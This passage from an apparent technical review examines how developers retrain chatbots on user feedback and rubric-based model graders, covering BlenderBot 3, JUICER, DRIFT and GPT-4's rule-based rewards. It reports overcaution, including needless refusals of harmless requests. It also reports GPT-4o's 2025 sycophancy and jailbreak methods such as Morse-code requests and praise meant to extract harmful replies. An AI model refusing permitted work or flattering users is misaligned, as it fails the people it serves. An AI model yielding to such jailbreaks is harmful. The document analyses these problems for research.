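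Kim and Kim's 2026 finding about stock apologies supports this explanation, and Meituan's cap on repeated examples guards against a similar danger.

Varying the message brought quality back to 87.7%. The chatbot could now learn to deflect particular subjects, but it still deflected too often. Mentioning a subject in the message doesn't help the model learn when that subject is harmless.

The fourth variant supplied that information. Suppose the classifier covered privacy in the invented case of the man and his sister's messages. The request to read her messages would be paired with a deflection as a good example, and his earlier request for help with an apology could be paired with a similar deflection as a bad example. To do well on both, the model would have to base its reply on what he was asking for. In Meta's experiment, the fourth variant restored quality to 90.4%, while 99.6% of replies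 in the most hostile conversations remained safe.

Xu and colleagues consider the fifth variant slightly better still. It had the highest safety score, but its quality score was 1.6 points lower than the fourth's. All the published safety scores are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit a test of 500 replies at each level of hostility. If so, the fifth variant's advantage in the most hostile conversations came from a single reply. The drop from 64.2% to 59.8% after the first retraining could also be due to chance.

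### Limits of the safety scores

The same classifier picked out the unsafe replies for training and scored the new replies for safety, so, as at Meituan, any failures it couldn't detect would be missing from both the training data and the evaluation results. No people rated the five variants. In 2020, people who judged baked-in replies in hostile conversations found about a quarter of them unacceptable. The newer training may well have been better, but a score of 99.6% from the classifier doesn't establish that people would also judge the replies safe.

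The test also gave full marks for changing the subject. A program made the replacement replies by filling in templates, so no person or model wrote one for a particular conversation. This took very little work, but a template can't give a man advice about trust in his family or answer the safe part of a mixed request. BlenderBot's researchers were mostly concerned with insults, hate speech and other offensive language, for which a change of subject is often good enough, but someone asking about a dangerous drug combination may need an answer.

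### Retraining the safety classifier

The same deployment data improved the classifier that screened BlenderBot's replies. Xu and colleagues measured its ability to find unsafe messages with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A classifier scores well only if its precision and recall are both high. With 90% precision but 36% recall, for example, it would score about 51%.

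On messages from the deployment, the original classifier scored 51.4% and the retrained one 98.4%. Part of the gap exists because the original classifier was running during the deployment, so any unsafe chatbot replies in the test data were ones it had missed. It would probably have scored better on all the chatbot's generated replies, including those it blocked.

The result still suggests that a developer can teach a classifier to catch failures it used to miss, provided people find and label them. Crowdworkers had labelled both the messages that users complained about and many that no user had flagged.

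On older public datasets, three of the retrained classifier's four scores stayed the same or rose slightly, but its score on messages that people had written to fool a classifier fell from 86.2% to 78.7%. Xu and colleagues nonetheless describe performance on these datasets as unaffected. The retrained classifier had become much better at detecting the failures in BlenderBot's traffic, so a developer that tested it only on recent traffic would have missed the decline.

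### Ratings of the final chatbot

Meta then retrained the full 175-billion-parameter chatbot in three rounds. The reward model and the new safety classifier labelled replies as good or bad, and the researchers ignored labels that the models were less than 80% confident in. They also discarded good replies from conversations with users who had produced unsafe examples. When the researchers analysed errors, they found that the reward model had missed some bad replies, such as ones that repeated phrases or lacked punctuation, so for the second round they added simple rules to catch them.

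Crowdworkers compared the old and new versions on 213 conversations from the deployment. They rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good. The figure rose to 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

The public's ratings also favored the new chatbot, though less clearly. Across 957 conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of the new chatbot's replies and 2.12% of the old one's, and a thumbs-down to 1.40% and 1.63%, respectively. They marked fewer of the new chatbot's replies as inappropriate or off topic, but more as nonsensical or repetitive. Both versions used the retrained safety classifier, so this comparison doesn't measure any benefit from the better classifier.

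The crowdworkers' ratings are good evidence that the retraining improved ordinary conversation. They are much weaker evidence about how safely the model responds to unsafe messages, because the researchers chose only conversations whose preceding messages were safe. The account of the large model's training doesn't mention the canned replies, so the 94.4% is not evidence that they worked in that model.

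## Corrections guided by the user's complaint: JUICER and later work

BlenderBot 3's canned changes of subject were not tailored to what a particular user wanted. A user's complaint can reveal this. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) presents JUICER, a method for learning from such complaints. It trains one model to recognise bad replies and another to rewrite them using the user's complaint.

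JUICER wasn't about safety. Its chatbot mostly failed by searching for the wrong thing, misusing the search results or going off topic. But two features of its method matter for a developer who wants to correct unsafe replies the same way. A model writes the replacement replies, and the method assumes that users complain about the right things.

### From complaint to replacement reply

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user says that he likes watermelons. The chatbot says it likes them too, and asks whether he has heard of Harry Styles. The user objects to the "quick topic change" and suggests talking about fruit drinks. He could also write a *gold correction*, the reply the chatbot should have given, here that watermelons taste great in drinks. Few users would write one, so JUICER uses a small number of gold corrections to learn how to write the rest.

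The developer first trains two models on the labeled conversations. The satisfaction classifier takes the conversation, the chatbot's reply and the user's next message, and estimates whether the reply was good. The reply corrector takes the conversation, the bad reply and the complaint, and learns to produce the gold correction. It also learns from "self-corrections", cases in which the chatbot gave a better reply after the user complained about a bad one.

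The classifier then labels the replies that nobody rated. For each bad reply, the corrector generates 60 candidate replacements. The classifier scores them, and JUICER keeps the best one, or drops the case if all 60 score badly.

A complaint such as "You are talking nonsense!" is strong evidence that a reply was bad, but it contains little information the corrector can use to fix the reply. JUICER therefore also estimates which cases are correctable. It compares the complaint with the chatbot's next reply in the original conversation, and if the two are similar in meaning, it assumes the complaint was specific enough to act on. About 62% of cases passed this filter.

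Finally, the developer retrains the chatbot on the good and corrected replies. One version of JUICER also uses the bad replies, through a method called DIRECTOR. DIRECTOR gives the chatbot a second output, which estimates whether each word belongs in a good reply and steers the chatbot away from words that don't.

The check on the candidates is fairly weak. No user has responded to a candidate, so the classifier scores it without the next message, which is its best evidence. It approved at least one candidate in 16,893 of 16,989 cases, or 99.4%. Choosing the best of 60 can also magnify the classifier's errors. If one candidate in a hundred has a flaw that the classifier wrongly scores as a strength, a batch of 60 has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99^60) of containing at least one such candidate, and the classifier would tend to pick it.

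### Testing JUICER with most labels hidden

Shi and colleagues used a dataset called FITS, in which crowdworkers talked to chatbots that could search the internet. It has about 39,000 chatbot turns, all rated. Whenever crowdworkers rated a reply as bad, they had to explain why in their next message. To imitate a real deployment, the researchers kept the ratings and gold corrections for a random 20% of the training turns and hid them for the rest. They kept all the complaints, since these were part of the conversations. The labelled 20% contained 7,768 turns and 1,376 gold corrections.

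Including the user's next message raised the classifier's balanced accuracy from about 75% to about 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on good replies and the accuracy on bad ones, so guessing would score 50%. Much of the gain probably comes from the rule that every bad reply had to be followed by a complaint. A classifier could therefore do well just by telling complaints from ordinary messages.

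The researchers also tested the classifier on 923 replies from real conversations with BlenderBot 3, whose users didn't have to explain anything. Giving the classifier the user's next message raised balanced accuracy only from 56.6% to 59.7%, but raised the F1 score more, from 64.8% to 71.2%. The classifier had not been trained on such conversations and might have done better if it had been.

The researchers tested the corrector by measuring how much the wording of its replies overlapped with the gold corrections, on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 20.2 with the complaints and 18.4 without them. Removing the self-corrections but keeping the complaints lowered the score more, to 16.2.

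A complaint can help even if it doesn't contain the answer. One chatbot said that the English and the French had fought the Wars of the Roses. The user objected only that this didn't match the search results, and the corrector then named the houses of York and Lancaster. It must have taken the names from the search results, which the researchers had supplied, or from its own training. In a real BlenderBot 3 conversation, a user complained that a reply about a pizza expo didn't explain how to make pizza. The complaint helped the corrector return to the subject, but the correction still falsely claimed that "the best sauce is fresh basil".

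### How much the retrained chatbot improved

The researchers retrained the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 2 in several ways. Crowdworkers talked with most of the resulting chatbots, rated each reply and gave an overall score. The last column of the table shows word overlap with gold corrections on topics absent from the training data.

| Training of BlenderBot 2 | Replies rated good | Overall score out of 5 | Word overlap |
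|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.2% | 3.09 | 15.3 |
| Gold corrections only | 39.4% | 2.89 | 17.9 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 | 18.5 |
| JUICER without the rewritten replies | Not reported | Not reported | 17.9 |
| JUICER without the filter for correctable cases | 41.4% | 3.08 | 18.0 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 | 17.7 |

With DIRECTOR, the share of good replies came close to the 47.0% achieved by the best chatbot trained on the full set of labels. When the chatbot didn't use DIRECTOR, people rated more of its replies as good but didn't like the conversations any better overall.

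The effect of the rewritten replies is less clear. No crowdworkers tested a chatbot trained without them, and the difference in word overlap is small. A chatbot trained only on gold corrections, with a quarter as many of them, scored 18.9, higher than JUICER itself, so differences this small may be noise. The rewrites made the retrained chatbot slightly better at predicting the gold corrections on all three test sets, which is modest evidence that they helped. The filter for correctable cases made almost no difference to people's ratings.

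The researchers also tried prompting BlenderBot 2 to fix its replies using the complaints, instead of using the trained corrector. After training on the results, word overlap was 15.2, no better than before. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which only much larger models could use written feedback this way. Today's chatbots do it routinely, and in later studies a strong general model usually writes the corrections from a prompt.

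### How often users show that they are dissatisfied

Ordinary users don't have to explain their complaints, as the crowdworkers in FITS did. Liu and colleagues labelled the feedback in 109 conversations from two public collections. WildChat contains the logs of people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots. More than half of users' later messages contained feedback, such as a correction or a rephrased request, and little of it was positive. GPT-4o-mini had trouble detecting this feedback. It identified only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it picked out contained any.

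Users can also be dissatisfied without showing it. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect disappointing ChatGPT replies from the user's next message. They used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the replies that disappointed them. Their measure averages a detector's precision over different thresholds, and guessing would score 17.8%. The best methods scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored 26%. A small model given only the chatbot's reply, not the user's next message, scored 32%.

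One of their examples shows why this is difficult. A user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, received ten, and then asked for "5 more". The user had marked the ten as unsatisfying, but someone enjoying the list could just as well have made the second request.

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 participants to do everyday tasks with one of 20 chatbots and to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. In one conversation, a nervous first-time traveller asked for help preparing for a trip to a conference. She found the chatbot's checklist generic and noticed that it ignored the conference, but in her next message she only asked for a more structured version. A rewriter guided by that message might have reorganised the checklist and left out the conference again.

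The researchers then searched the same 1,985 conversations for dissatisfaction specific enough to guide a rewrite. They found 1,000 cases in the private notes and only 450 in the messages. In an ordinary deployment, a system like JUICER would have missed many of these failures, and it might even have labelled the replies as good and trained on them.

### Whether the complaint improves the rewrite

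Liu and colleagues tested the value of complaints more directly than JUICER's developers had. They had GPT-4o-mini give new answers to messages whose original replies had led to complaints, once from scratch and once after seeing the old reply and the complaint. For comparison, it also answered randomly chosen messages from scratch. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each type.

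The table shows the results for data from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly simple questions written by people, while WildBench uses harder requests from real users. The two tests have different scales, but a higher score is better on both.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random messages, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
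| Messages that led to complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Messages that led to complaints, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the simple questions but worsened them on the hard ones. With data from LMSYS, using the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and it raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score. On WildBench, random messages gave slightly better results in every case than messages that had led to complaints.

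Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Suppose a user asks for a shop description and then writes "shorter". Training then pairs the shortened reply with the original request, which didn't mention length, so the model may learn to give short answers to people who didn't ask for them. Meituan's rule against using later messages in a replacement reply avoids this problem, but it would also rule out much of what JUICER does. A complaint is a safer guide when it is about something the chatbot should have got right without it, such as following an earlier instruction.

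A comparison of the rewritten replies supports this explanation. A reward model given only the original request scored the reply written with the complaint above the one written from scratch in 19% of pairs, and in 48% when it was also given the complaint. GPT-4o-mini had evidently used the complaints, but the replies written with them were still no better than those written from scratch.

Jin and colleagues got more encouraging results with newer models. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite disappointing replies, then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to prefer the rewrites to the originals. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, the model's style-adjusted win rate rose from 22.5% to 43.6% when the rewrites were guided by users' next messages, and to 48.1% when they were guided by users' private thoughts.

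It is unclear how much of this was due to the feedback. There were 1,000 rewrites based on private thoughts and only 450 based on messages, so any advantage of the thoughts may have come from better guidance or from the larger number of rewrites. The researchers also didn't test replies that GPT-5.4 wrote from scratch. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, such replies accounted for most of the improvement, because they came from a stronger model than the one being trained.

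### Training on complaints without a rewriter

A developer can also use the complaint as evidence that the original reply was bad. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used WildFeedback, a dataset based on WildChat in which GPT-4 had labelled users' reactions. About 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. In each preference pair, the worse reply was the one that had disappointed the user. The model being trained wrote the better reply after being shown the complaint and told to improve.

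After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7. A comparison method in which the model generated both replies ended at 46.2, which suggests that real failures make better negative examples than invented ones. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. Most of the adjusted gain appeared after a warm-up on 491 pairs in which the chatbot had itself recovered from a complaint, before the main training began.

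Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without a new reply altogether. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that it was supposed to say only yes or no. The method goes through the chatbot's reply word by word and calculates how likely the model was to write each word, first without the complaint and then with it. If these probabilities are *p* and *q*, the word's score is

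log(*q* / *p*).

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. For example, if the complaint cut the probability of continuing after "YES" from 50% to 5%, the score would be about −2.3. If the user had asked an unrelated question instead, the two probabilities would be similar and the model would hardly change. Meituan's preferred training method works on the same principle, but it relies on a confirmed diagnosis and repair instead of whatever the user wrote.

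The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it improved slightly on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, difficult requests and creative writing. Training on the same number of unfiltered WildChat conversations produced smaller gains and lowered performance on difficult requests from 14.0% to 13.4%. None of these tests measured safety.

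The method can also adapt a model to one person quickly. A simulated user wanted short, casual answers, and after 50 exchanges the retrained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the user later asked for the opposite style, the model soon reversed its behaviour. A user who wanted unsafe answers might be able to change a model just as fast. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts at manipulation.

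### When the user complains about a correct refusal

Suppose the chatbot in the invented case had refused to explain how to read the sister's messages, and the brother had replied, "Just give me the steps." He is dissatisfied and says exactly what he wants. JUICER's classifier would probably mark the refusal as bad, and its corrector would try to write the instructions.

The outcome under the other methods depends on how the model responds to pressure. A strong rewriter with good safety training might decline again with a better explanation, which could improve the data. But if the model gives in, the method of Wang and colleagues would produce a preference pair that ranks the instructions above the refusal. Self-distillation, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, would instead make the words of the refusal less likely, without producing a replacement reply for a reviewer to check.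 They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt, an idea related to self-revision under written principles.

Such complaints seem to be uncommon in ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS were refusals, and under 1% in WildChat. Refusals were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Still, 2.5% of 20,000 corrected replies would be 500 refusals. If half of those refusals were correct, those 250 examples could push the model towards answering requests it should decline. In Kim and Kim's experiments, a similar number of examples changed how often small models refused, although those examples made up a fifth of the training data. Correct refusals would also be more common among conversations that a safety classifier had flagged.

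A developer can't solve this by ignoring every complaint about a refusal, because some of them reveal over-refusal. A man helping his grandmother with her phone, at her request, might also write "Just give me the steps" after a needless refusal. Because the complaints are identical, someone has to check the original request against the policy before deciding whether to correct the refusal.

### When the user likes a bad reply

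In the original version of the invented case, the brother thanked the chatbot for the steps. Even without a thumbs-up, JUICER's classifier would probably classify the reply as good because of his thanks, so the developer would train on the reply instead of correcting it.

Some users praise harmful replies to encourage the chatbot to continue. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS messages that led to praise were jailbreaking attempts, meant to get the chatbot to break its safety rules.

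Ordinary users can cause problems too, as OpenAI found in 2025. On 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a possible safety risk, particularly for mental health and emotional dependence, and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

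In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a passage of its longer account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

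The tests before release didn't stop the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had asked its testers to focus on tone and style, not sycophancy. Some of them felt the model was slightly "off", but users liked it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, and this persuaded the company to release it. Users' approval had also helped to train the model, so a reply that was pleasing but bad for the user could do well in both training and testing.

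OpenAI responded by promising to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily. That could help with flattery, which people may come to regret, but it wouldn't help with harm to others. The brother might stay satisfied for years with the chatbot that gave him access to his sister's messages, and his sister can't rate the conversation.

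## GPT-4: production prompts, refusal rules and model graders

A developer can write down what a good reply looks like and have a model check replies against that description, instead of relying on users' reactions. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and described the process in the model's safety document, the *GPT-4 System Card*. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits details of how the company built its datasets, for reasons of competition and safety, so the number of prompts is unknown. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports controlled experiments at OpenAI on a revised version of the method.

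### Collecting and sorting the prompts

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 on people's demonstrations and their rankings of its replies. The model still gave some advice on committing crimes, and it refused innocent requests. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version answered that it was programmed not to help people obtain harmful products. OpenAI suspects that vague instructions to the people ranking the replies caused some of these faults.

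To correct both faults, OpenAI needed prompts likely to provoke one or the other. Most came from production traffic, with users' consent. OpenAI filtered the prompts and sorted them into content categories using the Moderation API (the classifier service Markov and colleagues describe), GPT-4 and human reviewers. GPT-4 worked from written instructions, without labelled examples. OpenAI added prompts from red-teamers and other datasets, as well as prompts generated by models.

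OpenAI describes sorting users' prompts, not the chatbot's replies, so a harmful request could enter the dataset even if the chatbot had refused it. A harmful reply to an innocent-looking request, such as a wrong dose in an answer about a child's fever, would have been much harder to find this way.

For most of the training, GPT-4 wrote new replies to the prompts and a grader scored them, so nobody had to write replacement replies. People wrote the rules for the grader.

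### Grading a reply with a rubric

The grader, which OpenAI calls a rule-based reward model, was also GPT-4, working from instructions alone. It received the new reply, a rubric written as a multiple-choice question and, optionally, the user's prompt.

The rubric for refusals has 18 options, lettered A to R. Option A is a short apology and a statement that the model can't comply, with no reasons and no mention of safety or policy. Option F covers refusals that judge the user or the request, G covers evasion and changes of subject, and H covers refusals that include anything extra. Options J to P cover various kinds of harmful content, and Q is a harmless reply that isn't a refusal.

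Under option E, a reply to someone in emotional distress must acknowledge their feelings and encourage them to seek help, but must not give a phone number. Mu and colleagues found in their experiments that some human raters had favoured replies with an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

The grader outputs its letter before its explanation, so the explanation may help a person check the decision but can't improve it.

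The reward for each letter the grader assigns depends on the prompt. OpenAI can reward the model for refusing a harmful request in the desired style and for not refusing a prompt known to be safe.

### One request from prompt to reward

This example uses the brother's request for help reading his sister's messages without her finding out, and assumes it was sorted as one for help with wrongdoing. OpenAI hasn't published the reward for each letter, so the rule scores below come from one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, which gave an ideal reply 1, an unacceptable but harmless reply −1/3, and a reply with disallowed content −1. The preference scores are invented stand-ins for those of the ordinary reward model, which learned from people's rankings and may score a helpful answer above a refusal.

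| Reply to the brother | Option | Preference score | Rule score | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| A refusal that scolds him for spying | F | 0.8 | −1/3 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| A change of subject | G | 0.2 | −1/3 | −0.13 | −0.47 |
| Steps for linking her account to his laptop | N | 3.0 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

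The total is the preference score plus a weight times the rule score. At weight 1, the instructions still score higher than the refusal, so training would teach the chatbot to give them. The refusal scores higher once the weight exceeds 1.25. OpenAI reports computing the best weights to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences, but doesn't explain how.

The 2024 method does this with pairs of replies whose correct order is known. For each pair, the penalty is

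max(0, 1 + *R*(worse) − *R*(better)),

where *R* is the total reward. The penalty disappears only when the better reply leads by at least 1. For the plain refusal and the instructions, it is 1.5 at weight 1 and zero at weight 2. In the actual method, the grader estimates the probability of each of about 20 simple features, such as whether a reply apologises or sounds judgmental, and a program fits a separate weight to each. There are so few weights that this takes minutes on a laptop.

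The rubric is strict about style. Changing the subject, which earned BlenderBot 3 full marks for safety, would fall under option G. A safe completion for the brother would probably fall under F or H. OpenAI later moved to safe completions for GPT-5, partly because a firm line between refusing and answering works poorly for questions with both good and bad uses.

Even the finished model didn't follow the rubric closely. In several of OpenAI's published examples, it refuses and then invites the user to ask about something else, in almost the same words as the rubric's example of option H.

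### Demonstrations of the desired refusal

Reinforcement learning can reward a reply only if the model writes it. A model that wrote a plain refusal once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of writing none in 500. OpenAI therefore added artificial demonstrations of the desired refusal style to the earlier fine-tuning, so that the model would produce such refusals often enough for the rewards to take effect.

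The later experiments support this reasoning up to a point. Before any safety training, a medium-sized model gave none of its refusals in the ideal style. After Mu and colleagues fine-tuned it on artificial demonstrations, it used that style for 56% of the requests it should refuse. Rule-based rewards then raised the figure to 77%. But with the same rewards and no demonstrations, the model reached 62%.

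### Correcting the reward data

OpenAI also rewrote some of the reward model's training data where it conflicted with the rules. If a person had ranked instructions for reading someone's messages above a refusal, the reward model would learn to favour the instructions while the grader penalised them. OpenAI would then have to give the grader's score more weight to overcome that preference. OpenAI doesn't disclose in the card how many rankings it changed or who changed them.

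A small amount of unsuitable reward data can do a lot of damage. In the 2024 experiments, Mu and colleagues trained one model on safety ratings from people, and their first attempt refused every permitted request in the test. Safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but they included three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Refusals were often ranked first for harmful requests, while only a third of the permitted requests came with an example of a bad refusal.

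To repair the data, the researchers replaced a weaker reply to each permitted request with one of about 50 stock refusals, now marked as bad. Meta had used similar negative examples to stop BlenderBot from deflecting in harmless conversations.

### Boundary prompts

To limit over-refusal, OpenAI had its models rewrite prompts for disallowed content as *boundary prompts*, which were as similar as possible but asked for something allowed. The grader then checked that GPT-4 didn't refuse them.

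The brother's request might become, "How can I find out whether someone is reading my messages without my knowing?" Most of the words are the same, but the user now wants to protect his own messages. A model learns much less about this difference from ordinary harmless prompts, since it can tell a request for a pasta recipe from a request for help with spying by the vocabulary.

If the rewriting model changed a request's words but kept its harmful purpose, OpenAI would reward GPT-4 for helping with it. OpenAI describes the prompts it used for rewarding answers as "guaranteed to be safe", but doesn't explain who guaranteed this. Rewriting also starts from requests that the sorting had already found, so it doesn't produce safe versions of the kinds of harmful request that the sorting missed.

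To defend against deliberate attacks, OpenAI had people try to get around the model's refusals and rank the replies. This made GPT-4 more robust but didn't stop jailbreaks. OpenAI also credits Shane Jones, a software engineer, with publicly identifying that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in English.

### Errors that users flagged

OpenAI dealt separately with hallucinations, its term for statements that a model makes up. Some are false claims about the world, such as the wrong year for a battle. To address these, OpenAI collected ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as not factual, and gathered labelled comparisons to train its reward models. The card doesn't specify who wrote the better reply in each comparison or how the labellers checked the facts.

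OpenAI also used flagged replies for testing. Reviewers checked a collection of them and established the correct facts where they could. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding factual errors.

Both uses depend on a user noticing the mistake. OpenAI warns elsewhere in the card that people may come to trust a model that is usually right, and stop checking it. Users may therefore become less likely to flag a chatbot's remaining errors as it improves. OpenAI still uses such flags, and its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on performance in cases that users flagged.

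### How GPT-4 corrected its own replies

The other kind of hallucination concerns a text that the user has supplied. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article about a museum, and the summary adds that the museum opened in 1987, a date the article doesn't mention. OpenAI produced comparisons for such errors without any flags from users, in four steps:

1. GPT-4 answers the prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and the answer, and lists any hallucinations.
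3. If it has found some, GPT-4 rewrites the answer without them.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer. If it finds nothing wrong, OpenAI keeps the old and new answers as a pair. Otherwise, the process repeats, up to five times.

The pairs went into the reward model's training data, with the rewritten answer as the better one. In the museum example, the reward model would learn to prefer the summary without the date.

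This is a sensible task to give a model because it has the article and can compare each claim with the text instead of relying on memory. The rewriter also has a specific list of faults to fix, which is more than a typical user complaint provides.

GPT-4 wrote the answer, listed the errors, made the corrections and approved the result. If it misread the article and confused the museum's founder with its architect, it might misread the same sentence when checking. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong" and may not double-check its work. It also found that training after the initial stage made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it was right. This evidence doesn't show how often the process failed, but it is a reason not to treat GPT-4's approval of its own work as independent confirmation.

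Repeating the loop doesn't solve this, because it stops the first time the checker finds nothing. If every rewrite retains an error that the checker misses 20% of the time, the flawed answer has a 20% chance of passing with one check and a 67% chance with up to five (1 − 0.8^5), assuming the checks are independent. More attempts give the rewriter more chances to fix an error, but they also give the checker more chances to miss it. A stricter version could require several clean checks in a row, or use a different model or a person for the last check.

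The checker can also wrongly list a correct statement as a hallucination. If the rewriter then removes the statement, the reward model will learn to prefer the less complete answer.

GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding this second kind of hallucination. OpenAI measured these errors with human evaluations and with GPT-4 as a classifier, so some may have been missed during both training and part of the testing. OpenAI reports that its work on hallucinations raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions, from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. It didn't check whether questions from that test appeared in the later stages of training.

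### The published safety results

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often. In a public test designed to provoke toxic text, 0.73% of GPT-4's outputs were toxic, compared with 6.48% of GPT-3.5's.

It's unclear how much the rules contributed to these large improvements. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 and might have followed safety instructions better even with the same training. Comparing the released GPT-4 with an early version would be fairer, and OpenAI published examples from both, but it gave its headline percentages only against GPT-3.5. It also combined the rule-based rewards with demonstrations, corrected reward data, boundary prompts and other measures, and didn't report results with any one of them left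 out.

The 82% and 29% figures come from prompts chosen to provoke bad replies, so they don't show how often users got one. A model could improve greatly on such prompts while the rate of bad replies in ordinary conversations, already low, barely changed.

### The controlled test of 2024

Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. They trained the first only to be helpful. For the second, they added safety data from experienced annotators, who rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal reply, either written themselves or copied from a model. For the third, the researchers used the same safety prompts, but with artificial demonstrations and rule-based rewards. This method required only 518 human-labelled replies, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

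Researchers on the team then judged replies without knowing which model had produced them. The last column gives results from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, on replies to 790 WildChat prompts that a moderation model had marked unsafe.

| Safety training | Replies without disallowed content | Permitted requests answered | Unsafe replies to WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 14.3% |
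| Ratings and ideal replies from people | 100% | 84.7% | 1.2% |
| Rules and a model grader | 97.3% | 97.0% | 4.8% |

The model trained on people's ratings was the safest, but it refused many harmless requests, including one for advice on stealing a base in baseball. Mu and colleagues favour the rule-based model because it had the best F1 score, which here gives equal weight to safety and willingness to answer. A developer worried about instructions for weapons might prefer the model trained on people's ratings, which gave a quarter as many unsafe replies, even though it refused more often.

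The comparison doesn't show that people are worse than models at judging replies. The annotators' ratings had already caused the total refusal described above, and a better balance of examples might have reduced over-refusal further. On a smaller model, the researchers also tried leaving out parts of the method and combining it with human ratings. Two column headings in the appendix seem to be swapped, so the labels below follow the paper's discussion of the results.

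| Training of the medium-sized model | Replies without disallowed content | Permitted requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Artificial demonstrations only | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Rule-based rewards only | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Both | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Ratings and ideal replies from people | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Ratings and ideal replies from people, plus rule-based rewards | 96.2% | 91.7% |

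The rewards accounted for most of the gain in safety, while the demonstrations mainly reduced needless refusals. This may be because the demonstrations included good answers to permitted requests as well as refusals, unlike those OpenAI describes for GPT-4. Adding the rules to people's ratings removed most of the needless refusals but made the model somewhat less safe. Mu and colleagues didn't test boundary prompts separately.

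The results also depend on having a capable grader. On the 518 labelled replies, the largest grader judged individual features correctly 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest only 43.8%. Models trained with weaker graders refused more permitted requests. The smaller models' test scores came from the same feature judgments used to train them, a weakness that Meta's and Meituan's tests shared. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company has used such rewards since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and warns that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight.

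People agreed with the automatic labels on 85% of the prompts that the labels marked as permitted. For the human evaluation, the researchers combined 198 harmless prompts from a public test with 155 WildChat prompts that the moderation model had flagged. They labeled at least 85 of the flagged prompts as permitted. They could correct these false alarms because they read the flagged prompts, but they didn't read the WildChat prompts that the moderation model had let through.

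## Human writers against model rewriting: Llama 2 and Constitutional AI

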